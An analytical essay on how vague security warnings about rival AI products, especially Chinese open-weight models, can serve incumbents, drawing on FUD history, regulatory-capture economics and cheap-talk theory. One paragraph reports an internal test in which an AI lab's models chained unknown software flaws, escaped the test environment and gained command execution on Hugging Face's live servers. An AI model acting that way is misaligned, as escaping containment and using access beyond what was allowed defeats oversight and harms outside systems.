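# Security scare narratives as an incumbent strategy in AI governance

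## What a security scare narrative is

A security scare narrative is a public claim that a rival's product is dangerous. The claim is too vague to check, but it gives buyers or regulators a reason to avoid the product. In July 2026 Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, described how a government might use one. Business Insider quoted his guess that the Trump administration would decide to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that use Chinese open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download). He thought the administration would not need a ban. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports his suggestion that the Federal Reserve could warn of possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and that the rationale would not have to be well-founded.

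Ball was predicting what a government would do, but companies have used the same method on their own behalf since long before AI. They are usually incumbents, meaning companies with an established market position that a newcomer or a cheaper product threatens.

### IBM, Amdahl and FUD

The older industry name for the method is FUD, "fear, uncertainty and doubt", which means selling by making buyers afraid of the alternative. The term comes from the market for mainframes, the large central computers that banks and governments ran. IBM dominated that market. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, founded Amdahl Corporation in 1970 to build cheaper machines that could replace IBM's. The first one shipped in 1975, and the Computer Museum History Center describes it as a "direct, drop-in replacement" for an IBM model. If the two machines did the same work and one cost less, IBM's sales staff had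 to give customers some other reason to stay, and Amdahl accused them of using fear.

The firmest early date for the accusation is 1979. O'Toole (2026), in *fud*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a report in the trade paper Computer Weekly of 29 March that year. It said that Amdahl had publicly clashed with Jacques Maisonrouge, chairman of IBM's World Trade Corporation, after describing IBM's marketing techniques as FUD. The widely quoted sentence about the fear, uncertainty and doubt that IBM's sales people "instill in the minds of potential customers" appears in *The New Hacker's Dictionary* of 1991, and O'Toole does not know where the dictionary's editor got it. It is also unclear whether Amdahl coined the abbreviation, because a clothing-trade magazine printed "FUD" in October 1975, in reference to nervous shoppers and sales staff.

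The dictionary's online version, the Jargon File, says under *FUD* that IBM's salespeople promised good things to customers who stayed, while "Dark Shadows loomed over the future of competitors' equipment". They did not have to allege a fault in Amdahl's computer, so Amdahl had nothing to disprove. After 1990 programmers came to associate the word mostly with Microsoft, and its meaning widened to any disinformation that a company uses against a competitor. The older sense is more useful for asking whether a given warning is false, because the wider one assumes that it is.

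FUD has also been an accusation from the start. Amdahl, who made the term famous, was competing with IBM and had as good a commercial reason to complain of scare tactics as IBM had to use them. Years later, according to Tech Monitor, he was still predicting that IBM would meet new competition by playing "its trump card, FUD". He may well have been right, but he was an interested party.

Security scare narratives harm defenders as well as the rival. *FUD* (2016), an essay on computer security, argues that exaggerated danger stops defenders from spending scarce money where it would do the most good. A company that buys protection against an imaginary threat has less left to spend on real ones.

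### How a scare reaches the rival

A security scare sometimes helps incumbents through regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised this objection to the AI laboratories that warn about open models. He argues that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything.

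A scare can also work without any rule, as long as buyers expect one. Regulatory risk is the chance, as a buyer sees it, that the authorities will later ban, restrict or penalise a product it adopts. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies considering open-weight models, lists "an evolving regulatory landscape" alongside licensing, privacy and security. The risk is real, and warning clients about it is an ordinary part of legal advice. But a bank that reads such advice and drops a lawful model as a precaution is an example of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful conduct because they are unsure of the law or fear a penalty.

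According to reporting quoted in *Kimi K3*, an essay in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing an advisory in 2025 on threats from Chinese AI laboratories. The advisory would in practice have discouraged US companies from using the laboratories' technology. This approach appeals to governments because they have to prove so little. Stout (2026) objects to it for that reason in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Someone who brings a trade complaint must show underpricing and injury, but manufactured regulatory risk would give the same protection without that proof.

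### Open and closed models, and who earns from them

In AI the cheaper rival is often an open-weight model. A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict and produce text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on private servers, and customers can use it only through an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) that the developer or a licensee runs. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and history private, which he thinks should make organisations cautious.

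Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is often confused with releasing open weights, which concerns how a developer distributes a model rather than how they build it. A laboratory that wants to distil a closed model needs only to put many questions to it and train on the answers, and can then publish the resulting model or keep it private. Axios notes that advocates of open models fear a crackdown on distillation as theft would also catch open-weight models that developers built independently.

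Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access by subscription or by use, and they can charge a premium as long as customers find nothing nearly as good for less. Open models can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The gap was smaller for Kimi K3, the model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI that set off Ball's remark. When it came out in July 2026, it cost on average $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by The Decoder. Even so, Interconnects argues that strong open models hurt closed laboratories by thinning their margins, which leaves less profit to reinvest and leads investors to value the companies lower. Closed laboratories therefore stand to gain when regulators look harder at open weights,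 although OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems for paying customers.

Chip makers see open-weight models differently, because a model that is free to download still needs hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and does not fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200 server even when compressed, so every organisation that wants its own copy has to buy or rent a lot of hardware. Nvidia has led the opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, and has released an open-weight model of its own. Cloud hosts rent out the hardware, and can sell computing time on a model they did not pay to train.

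Open models give start-ups a cheap base for their own products. Some start-ups also compete by publishing models themselves, as Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did in July 2026. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says one benefit of open models is that they move market control away from a few large developers, which those developers have reason to dislike.

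It is less clear how Chinese developers make any money from a model they give away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Moonshot can go on selling subscriptions and API access after others start hosting K3. Outside hosts also add computing capacity that Moonshot does not have to build, and it needs more, having stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it could not meet demand. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a longer-term strategy in which Chinese firms give the weights away, sell the technology around them and keep customers dependent on them. Stout doubts that a laboratory could ever raise the price of a free model enough to recover its losses. Sharma and Stout could both be right if the firms recover the money through a product other than the model.

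Hardly anyone in the industry, then, can talk about the safety of open weights without a stake in the answer.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Every side has money at stake, but who profits from a warning doesn't settle whether it is sincere or accurate, which are separate questions. For example, when an established maker of payroll software warns its customers about a cheaper competitor, it may or may not believe the warning, and the warning may be true or false in either case.

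| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The warner believes it** | Engineers find that the rival program sends salary files unencrypted, and say so. | Engineers misread a test log and report, in good faith, a leak that never happened. |
| **The warner does not believe it** | A sales manager makes up a leak to save a contract, and there happens to be one. | A sales manager makes up a leak, and there is none. |

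A genuine warning is one whose issuer believes it and has evidence for it. It may still turn out to be wrong, as with the misread log. A strategic warning is issued, timed or worded for commercial or political gain, whether or not it is true. A warning can be both. Suppose the engineers find the real leak in March, but the company withholds the news until June, when the rival bids for the company's biggest customer. The warning is true and the company believes it, but the company chose the date to win a contract. Proof of a commercial motive would not show that the company was lying or that the salary files were safe.

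Real cases are harder to place in the table, mostly because their claims are vague. In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Dublin that companies using Chinese models should consider the "safety and security elements", and that for cybersecurity they would want to be on Western ones. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (Global Times, 2026) reports the remarks, citing Bloomberg. She named no model or flaw in those remarks, so listeners have nothing to check. That makes her claim a security scare narrative, though she may fully believe it. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the matter, quoted an unnamed expert who said that Western companies feel pressure from Chinese competition and that there is too little technical evidence to assume Western models are inherently safer. Only the point about evidence bears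 on whether Friar was right.

People often judge whether a claim is true by the motives of whoever makes it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of US laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. But someone who honestly feared misuse would also have reason to lobby, and even if Krikorian is right about motive, the security claims may still be true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that once weights are out, a developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, also states that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by further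 training. These points are true whether or not Anthropic profits from making them. They do not establish the size of the marginal risk, meaning the danger a product adds beyond what people could already do without it, which has to be measured.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, extends FUD to companies that warn about their own products, such as Anthropic when it held back its Claude Mythos Preview model over cybersecurity fears. He thinks such warnings present the company as the only one fit to be trusted with the technology, and that people should see them only as a way to manufacture public trust. The suspicion is reasonable, but he does not consider whether Mythos could do what Anthropic feared. A profit motive also cannot explain one of his examples, the 2023 call for a pause from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with no model to sell.

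### Strategic reassurance

Strategic reassurance is the opposite of a strategic warning. The speaker plays down a danger because rules against it would cost them money. Tobacco companies did this for decades when they cast doubt on research linking smoking to cancer. Opponents of AI regulation can have the same incentive, so their claims need the same scrutiny as warnings do.

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and others published a letter urging US policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, as TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported. The signers argued, among other things, that openness is good for security. OpenAI also signed, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*, although it had been warning officials about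 powerful open models. Several signers sell the chips, servers and cloud services that open models run on, but their claim may still be true. Stout, for instance, thinks that local open models may be the only affordable way to put phishing detection on billions of devices. But "strengthens security" is about as hard to check as "consider the security elements", because it doesn't specify which model is meant or what it is safer than.

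Reassurance can be sincere too. In the Interconnects essay, a writer who has built open models himself wrote that an open release of Mythos would do relatively minor harm and that others had over-hyped the risks. He seems to mean it, but he also acknowledged that there are very few public evaluations of AI in cybersecurity, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on his view.

Few kinds of evidence bear on both the sincerity and the accuracy of a security warning. Economic theory can explain when a vague warning benefits the speaker and how much a listener should discount it. Internal documents, such as the memos from Microsoft's campaigns against open-source software, come closest to a record of motive, but a plan to frighten customers doesn't show whether the rival's product had faults. Studies of behaviour under unclear law can test whether doubt alone deters people, but they reveal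 nothing about whoever spread the doubt. Courts can make a government or company justify a security claim, though a ruling settles only whether the claim met a particular legal standard. In the 2026 fights over AI, the parties' public positions can be compared with their interests, but much of the private record remains closed. Studies of what companies tell policymakers can find patterns across many speakers that no single statement would reveal. An independent test of the product is the best evidence of accuracy, though it can confirm a warning from someone who never cared whether it was true.

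## Why vague warnings can pay, and what they can tell a listener

A vague warning costs almost nothing to make, so even a modest gain can make it worthwhile. Economists have studied where that gain comes from, mostly in industries such as trucking and oil. Separately, they have studied how much a careful listener can learn from a speaker who stands to gain. Hardly any of this work concerned AI, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

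### Why companies want rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit" rather than mainly to protect the public. The state can compel people, which no company can, and Stigler thought an industry might want to use that power to get money, limit new competitors, act against substitute products, and help fix prices.

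Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers to entry than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He thought industries also want to suppress substitutes, as butter producers do with margarine. An open-weight model is both a new competitor and a substitute, so on Stigler's theory closed laboratories would want rules against it.

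Stigler's best evidence came from state weight limits on trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. These limits can be an honest public measure, since heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler reasoned that if railways had influenced the rules, limits would be lowest in states with short rail journeys, where railways feared trucks most. Comparing the 48 states, and allowing for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads, he found that the limit on four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

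States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as we would expect if legislators cared about road damage. Both railway pressure and a reasonable worry about roads seem to have shaped the weight limits.

The American oil import quotas are closer to the AI dispute, because their defenders appealed to national security. The United States limited foreign oil, officially so that it would have enough of its own in a war. Stigler put the cost to consumers at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American. Few voters will study oil policy to save $25, while the refiners had a great deal to gain and could offer a party money and votes. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, because the treasury would have received the profits from restricting foreign oil. That is good evidence about the motive for the quotas, but not about whether dependence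 on foreign oil was dangerous.

Stigler's theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. In one of his tests, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

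He also found that politics can favour small companies. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%, because small refiners had more political weight than market share. A small American AI laboratory might benefit in the same way, but a Chinese start-up has no voters in any congressional district to give it that political weight.

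Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that should constrain them, because each company gains a lot from a badly designed rule while each member of the public loses only a little. He would mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, injury and contract. But much of this law's effect comes after harm has happened, so it offers little protection against irreversible harm.

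### Raising a rival's costs

Stigler explained why an industry might want a rule that keeps outsiders away, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a single company might want a rule that raises everyone's costs, including its own.

The traditional way to drive out a competitor is to sell at a loss until it gives up, but the larger company loses money faster because it sells more. Raising the competitor's costs avoids those losses. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the larger company can raise its price or take more of the market even if the rival never closes. Raising a rival's costs may also cost the larger company very little. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and is "virtually costless" to the company behind it.

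They also worked out when the strategy pays. Suppose one large company sets the price and many small ones follow it, and a new rule raises costs for all of them. If the large company keeps its output steady, the market price rises by some fraction of the small companies' extra cost. The rule is profitable for the large company if that price rise exceeds its own extra cost per unit. The fraction, after some rearranging, is:

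s × e / (s × e + d)

Here s is the small companies' share of the market, e is the percentage by which their output rises when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which customers' demand falls. If the small companies hold 40% of the market, e is 2 and d is 0.8, the fraction is one half, so a rule that adds $10 to their cost per unit lets the large company charge $5 more. The large company's profit rises even if the rule adds $4 to its own cost per unit. The fraction is larger when customers cannot easily do without the product.

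A rule like this for AI might require every developer to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model if something went wrong. A closed laboratory already runs its model on its own servers, so it could comply cheaply. The developer of an open-weight model could not comply, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The rule might still be a good one, since a model that its developer can withdraw is easier to control.

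A warning can raise a rival's costs even if no rule follows. Salop and Scheffman mention advertising races, in which an efficient advertiser spends more to make weaker rivals match it. A security scare similarly forces a rival to commission audits, answer questionnaires and send engineers to reassure customers, and a smaller company spreads that expense over fewer sales.

Salop and Scheffman assume one leader and many small followers, which is only roughly true of AI. AI has several large closed laboratories, and Nvidia, a large company, has released an open-weight model. Salop and Scheffman also allow for cases in which customers gain. If the strategy raises demand, for example through a standard that improves the product, buyers can be better off despite a higher price. So they list harm to consumers as a separate condition, which a critic has to show in addition to profit for the leader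 and injury to its rivals.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a costly rule imposed on its rivals will do better if somebody else argues for it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) takes its title from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers could supply money.

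Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission at the time, but the idea came from an earlier government job. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and hoped to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, companies did not always oppose the expensive rules he wanted to remove, and some feared he would succeed. He found a precedent in Magna Carta, which required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London weavers' standard dimensions.

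Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had served in several administrations, reports the same pattern everywhere, though the winning moral arguments varied a lot between administrations. If so, a company that wants a rule will tend to stress whichever worry the current government shares. It might talk about misuse by criminals under one president and about China under another, while sincerely believing that both are concerns.

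Some people in AI belong to both groups. Amodei warns that a developer cannot withdraw released weights, and he runs a company that sells a closed model. Yandle's theory offers no way to tell how much such a person is motivated by conviction, like the Baptists, and how much by profit, like the bootleggers. It also doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol, since a coalition of sincere and self-interested people can ask for a good rule or a bad one.

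Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length about the Food and Drug Administration, objects to the way people use Stigler's theory, because a rule that suits a company does not by itself prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), he and David Moss set a stricter standard. The accuser should show that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it.

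Drug regulation shows why the stricter standard matters. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who accepts a softened form of much of Stigler's argument. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank rules of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman thinks a rule can improve safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies would have their advantage even if none of them had ever asked for it. Likewise, a licensing scheme for AI that happened to favour OpenAI would not count as capture for that reason alone. One would also want to know who drafted it, what they said in private, and whether a less restrictive rule would have worked.

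### When a buyer backs out

A warning can also pay when no rule exists and none ever arrives, and the buyer's arithmetic explains why.

Suppose a company could save an amount S by switching to a cheaper open-weight model, but sees a probability p that the authorities will later ban the model. A ban would cost the company L, which covers rebuilding its software, repeating its compliance work and losing any future savings. Switching saves money on average if p × L is less than S, so the company will accept any probability of a ban below the break-even point, S/L.

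Suppose two companies would each save $3 million, but one is a start-up that could replace the model in a few weeks and the other is a bank that would have to revalidate every system the model touches.

| | Start-up | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from switching (S) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Loss if a ban comes (L) | $5 million | $30 million |
| Break-even chance of a ban (S/L) | 60% | 10% |
| Expected loss when p is 2% | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
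| Expected loss when p is 12% | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |

If a warning raises p from 2% to 12%, the start-up still switches but the bank no longer does, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank only has to think that a regulator might come to believe the model is dangerous, or might act as if it did, even if the bank doesn't believe this itself.

When the saving is $3 million, the warning changes the decision of every company whose L lies between $25 million and $150 million. Companies with more to lose had already refused the model, and those with less to lose will use it despite the warning. The companies in between are likely to be banks, hospitals and government suppliers, which also tend to sign large contracts. A scare can therefore protect a good part of the incumbent's revenue even if most users of the rival product keep using it.

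Vagueness helps here, as it helped IBM, because a rival can't easily lower p again without a named flaw to fix or disprove.

The chance p also depends on which legal tool the buyer has in mind. Stout points out that putting a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, would not stop an American from downloading its public model. A ban on government purchases would seriously harm a contractor but not affect the start-up. Buyers who hear only that "restrictions" are possible can't tell which kind to expect, and a cautious buyer will assume the one that would harm them most.

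The calculation assumes a buyer who cares only about average outcomes. Real buyers are probably more cautious, since a manager may get little credit for saving $3 million but may lose their job if they have to explain a banned system to the board. Researchers have had to measure how much unclear law actually deters people.

A company also has reason to wait if the rules may soon become clear. Suppose the $3 million comes as $1 million a year for three years, and the government will decide within a year whether to ban the model. A company that waits, and switches only if no ban comes, gives up the first year's saving but avoids the risk of losing L. In millions of dollars, switching now is worth 3 − 30p to the bank, and waiting is worth 2 × (1 − p).

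At p = 5%, switching now is worth $1.5 million on average, which is better than never switching, but waiting is worth $1.9 million. The option to wait lowers the bank's break-even point from 10% to about 3.6%, and the start-up's from 60% to about 33%. Economists call the bank's gain from waiting option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

Announcing that rules are coming can therefore hold back buyers who would have accepted the risk itself. While they wait, the incumbent keeps a year of revenue. If the government then postpones its decision, the bank faces nearly the same choice and will probably wait again.

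The value of keeping options open also counts in favour of some warnings. A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights. A regulator who doesn't yet know how dangerous a new model is may therefore reasonably ask its developer to hold back the weights for a few months of tests, even if danger is unlikely. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on what the tests could reveal and what users would lose by waiting. A delay also benefits the developer's closed competitors, which gives them an incentive to recommend it.

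### What talk alone can convey

A listener who understands all this may be tempted to ignore interested warnings altogether, but that would throw away information.

Cheap talk is a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. Friar's remark in Dublin about Chinese models is close to a pure case. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such talk can convey information when the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, but only in coarse categories.

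In an AI version of their standard example, the danger of a rival's model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as it could be). The warner knows the true value and the regulator does not. The regulator chooses how strictly to restrict the model, also from 0 to 1, and wants the restriction to match the danger. The warner wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, the warner's bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual restriction and the one it wanted. Both sides know this setup, including b.

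The warner can't just report the exact number. Suppose b is 0.05 and the true danger is 0.40. If the regulator took reports at face value, the warner would say 0.45. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, the warner would exaggerate more to compensate, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Broad categories are more reliable because the warner could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead to a stricter rule than even the warner wants.

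The regulator responds to each category by choosing its midpoint. For the categories to be stable, a warner exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the categories on either side. It follows that each category is 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 0.05, the step is 0.2 and at most three categories fit, because with four the extra widths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) would add up to more than the whole scale.

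| Message | True danger | Width | Regulator's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "Severe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A warner who knows that the danger is 0.45 wants a restriction of 0.50. Saying "moderate" leads to a restriction of 0.30, and saying "severe" leads to one of 0.73. Since 0.30 is closer to 0.50, the warner has no reason to exaggerate.

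The most alarming message is also the vaguest. A model at 0.5 and a model at 1 both get the word "severe" and a restriction of 0.73, so the regulator is too strict with the first and too lax with the second. Even so, the three messages reduce the regulator's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. As the bias grows, the categories merge. At b = 0.25 or more only one is left, and the regulator learns nothing from the warning.

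Vagueness is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Even a well-informed warner with a small bias speaks in broad terms, because the regulator would not believe anything more precise. The example also works in reverse for strategic reassurance, where a speaker wants slightly less restriction than the danger warrants. Here b is negative, and the most soothing message is the vaguest. With a bias of the same size, "this is minor" would cover every danger level from 0 to 0.533.

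Regulators may also ignore every warning from a closed laboratory. The laboratory then has no reason to word its warnings carefully, and because they are carelessly worded, the regulators are justified in ignoring them.

Crawford and Sobel's example depends on a warner who cares about the truth to some degree, and wants a harmless model restricted less than a dangerous one. A sales manager who wanted the rival gone regardless of the danger would always choose the strongest word available, and the regulator would learn nothing from it. The regulator also has to know the warner's bias. In AI, the regulator can usually guess the direction of that bias from who sells what, but not its size. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether commercial interest distorts its judgement of Chinese models a little or completely.

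A larger problem is that AI warners often don't know how great the danger is. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert whose information may be wrong and who wants to look accurate. They found that such an expert, even with no product to sell, typically does not want to report honestly and can credibly convey only part of what they know. For example, a tester who finds a sign of a backdoor in a model that everyone else thinks is clean may soften the finding to avoid looking foolish if the test later proves faulty. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's set-up, the truth eventually comes out and people judge the expert by it. With AI it may not, because if a government restricts a model and no attack follows, the warner can say the restriction worked and critics can say there was never a threat.

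*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model some independent information and finds that the sender's messages may become less informative. Exaggeration is less risky for a sender who knows that the listener's own evidence will partly correct it. A regulator should still want its own testers, but it shouldn't expect the laboratories to become franker as a result.

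Public warnings reach voters as well as officials. *Expert Captured Democracies* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy) models a biased expert who speaks to an electorate. The expert's endorsements of parties hurt voters because the parties start to serve the expert's interests, while the expert's arguments for policies help voters by making policies respond to information. Endorsements and policy arguments together often serve voters better than either alone. So a laboratory that backs friendly candidates is more worrying if it doesn't also publicly argue for particular policies.

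Finally, the example treats restricting too much and restricting too little as equally bad, which poorly fits irreversible harm. If losses instead grew in proportion to the error, and being too lax were nine times as bad as being too strict, a regulator who heard "severe" for the same range of dangers would choose about 0.95 instead of 0.73. This may be the right response to a real catastrophe, but it also makes the "severe" label far more valuable to anyone who wants a competitor restricted, so warners would use it more often and it would be less informative.

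### Claims a listener can check, and signals that cost something

A listener can learn much more from a warning if the warner can show evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) divides most earlier research into cheap talk, where speakers can say anything, and verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold facts but cannot lie. Suppose a laboratory has tested a rival's model with 100 attacks and wants to alarm the regulator. It has a log of the results that it can publish or keep private but cannot forge. If 90 attacks succeeded, it will publish. A regulator who sees no log will therefore assume that fewer than 90 succeeded, so a laboratory with 80 successes should also publish, in case the regulator assumes it had fewer. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until the only laboratory with nothing to gain from publishing is the one whose attacks all failed.

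A sceptical listener should treat "we have found serious problems", with no details, as if the speaker had found very little. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that this kind of scepticism may be enough without competing sources if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows both the subject and what the interested parties want. If the decision-maker lacks these advantages, competition between sources does not generally make up for it. In some settings, good decisions require both competition and scepticism.

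A warner can have a good reason to withhold evidence, though. Publishing a working attack helps attackers, and an intelligence agency may have to protect its source. The regulator then can't tell a warner with strong evidence from one with none. A laboratory could also run twenty tests and publish only the one its rival failed, and the published log would still be true. Scepticism only works if the listener knows what else the speaker might have shown. Chip makers and others who profit from open-weight models can choose favourable tests in the same way.

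Kartik is interested in the case between the two kinds of model, where speakers can lie but are penalized for it. Company executives are often in that position. An executive who invents a specific flaw in a competitor's product risks a lawsuit, while one who says that customers should think about security has told no specific lie. The law therefore discourages precise falsehoods more than vague ones.

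A costly signal is a message that would not be worth sending if it were false. Kreps and Sobel (1994) introduce the subject with the standard example of a used-car seller who knows how good the car is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller can offer a warranty. Suppose a breakdown costs $2,000 to repair, and a sound car has a 5% chance of one and a bad car 60%. The warranty then costs the seller of a sound car $100 on average and the seller of a bad car $1,200. If buyers will pay $800 more for a car with a warranty, only the seller of a sound car gains by offering it.

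The size of the expense matters less than whether it would deter someone making a false claim. When Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model over cybersecurity fears, it gave up sales, which looks like a costly signal. But if the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, a company with no real fears could have done the same. Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to compare the value of the publicity with the lost sales.

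OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 is a better candidate. The company admitted that during an internal test its models combined several software flaws unknown to the software's makers, broke out of the test environment and gained the ability to run commands on the live servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Because the admission is embarrassing, it is more believable than a remark about a competitor. It is also evidence about a closed laboratory's own systems, and Stout used it to argue that laboratories should contain those systems before asking for limits on open ones.

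A warner might also spend money to show that a warning is sincere. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) studies senders who can publicly destroy some of their own money when they send a message. This can let the warner in Crawford and Sobel's model convey more. A warner who wants stricter rules for greater dangers gains more from a strict rule when the danger is great, and so will burn more money to get one. But a company that would profit equally from a ban on a harmless rival and a ban on a dangerous one would burn the same amount in both cases, so an expensive lobbying campaign is weak evidence of sincerity. Even a perfect costly signal establishes only that the sender believes the claim, which may still be false, just as a seller can honestly offer a warranty on a car with a crack they don't know about.

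### Opposed advocates

When no single speaker is reliable, a regulator can set speakers against each other, as courts do. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why this can work better than hiring one neutral investigator. Suppose a regulator may restrict a model or promote it, and will leave things as they are if the evidence is balanced. Finding evidence for either side takes effort that the regulator cannot see, so it can only reward people according to the decision. A single investigator who has found evidence for restriction then has little reason to look for evidence against it, because the two would cancel out and produce the same result as finding nothing. Two advocates who each gain only if their own side wins will both keep looking.

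In the fight over open weights, the two sides are roughly closed laboratories and an opposing group of chip makers and open-model developers. Regulators benefit from hearing both sides only if the advocates bring facts. If one side says only "consider the security elements" and the other says only "openness strengthens security", the regulator learns almost nothing. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side.

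The two sides are also not fully opposed. OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of downloadable models while it was warning officials about powerful ones. If a rule would burden open and closed developers alike, neither side has a reason to look for evidence for it. Somebody has to speak for the people an AI-assisted attack would hurt, or for small companies that would lose a cheap tool, and those advocates seldom have the budget of OpenAI or Nvidia.

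Leaving things as they are also has a different effect for open weights than for most products. Before a release, it keeps the model private, but afterwards the model stays available for good, whatever evidence emerges later. An unresolved argument therefore favors opponents of the release beforehand and supporters afterwards, so it matters a great deal when the two sides argue.

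## Internal documents from the campaigns against open-source software

Theory can explain why a vague warning might benefit a company, but it can't show that a particular company set out to frighten people. That requires evidence of what its staff told each other, which outsiders usually get only from leaks, lawsuits or payment records.

Microsoft's programmers made test versions of Windows show an error message to anyone running them on DR-DOS, a rival to Microsoft's own MS-DOS. In a February 1992 email, Brad Silverberg, the executive in charge of Windows, wrote that the user was supposed to "feel uncomfortable", blame DR-DOS for any bugs and go out and buy MS-DOS. The email came out in a lawsuit that Caldera, a later owner of DR-DOS, brought in 1996, and it is very clear evidence of intent. But Microsoft switched the message off before it released the finished Windows 3.1, so the email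 is poor evidence that the message reduced DR-DOS's sales. It also doesn't show whether DR-DOS had bugs.

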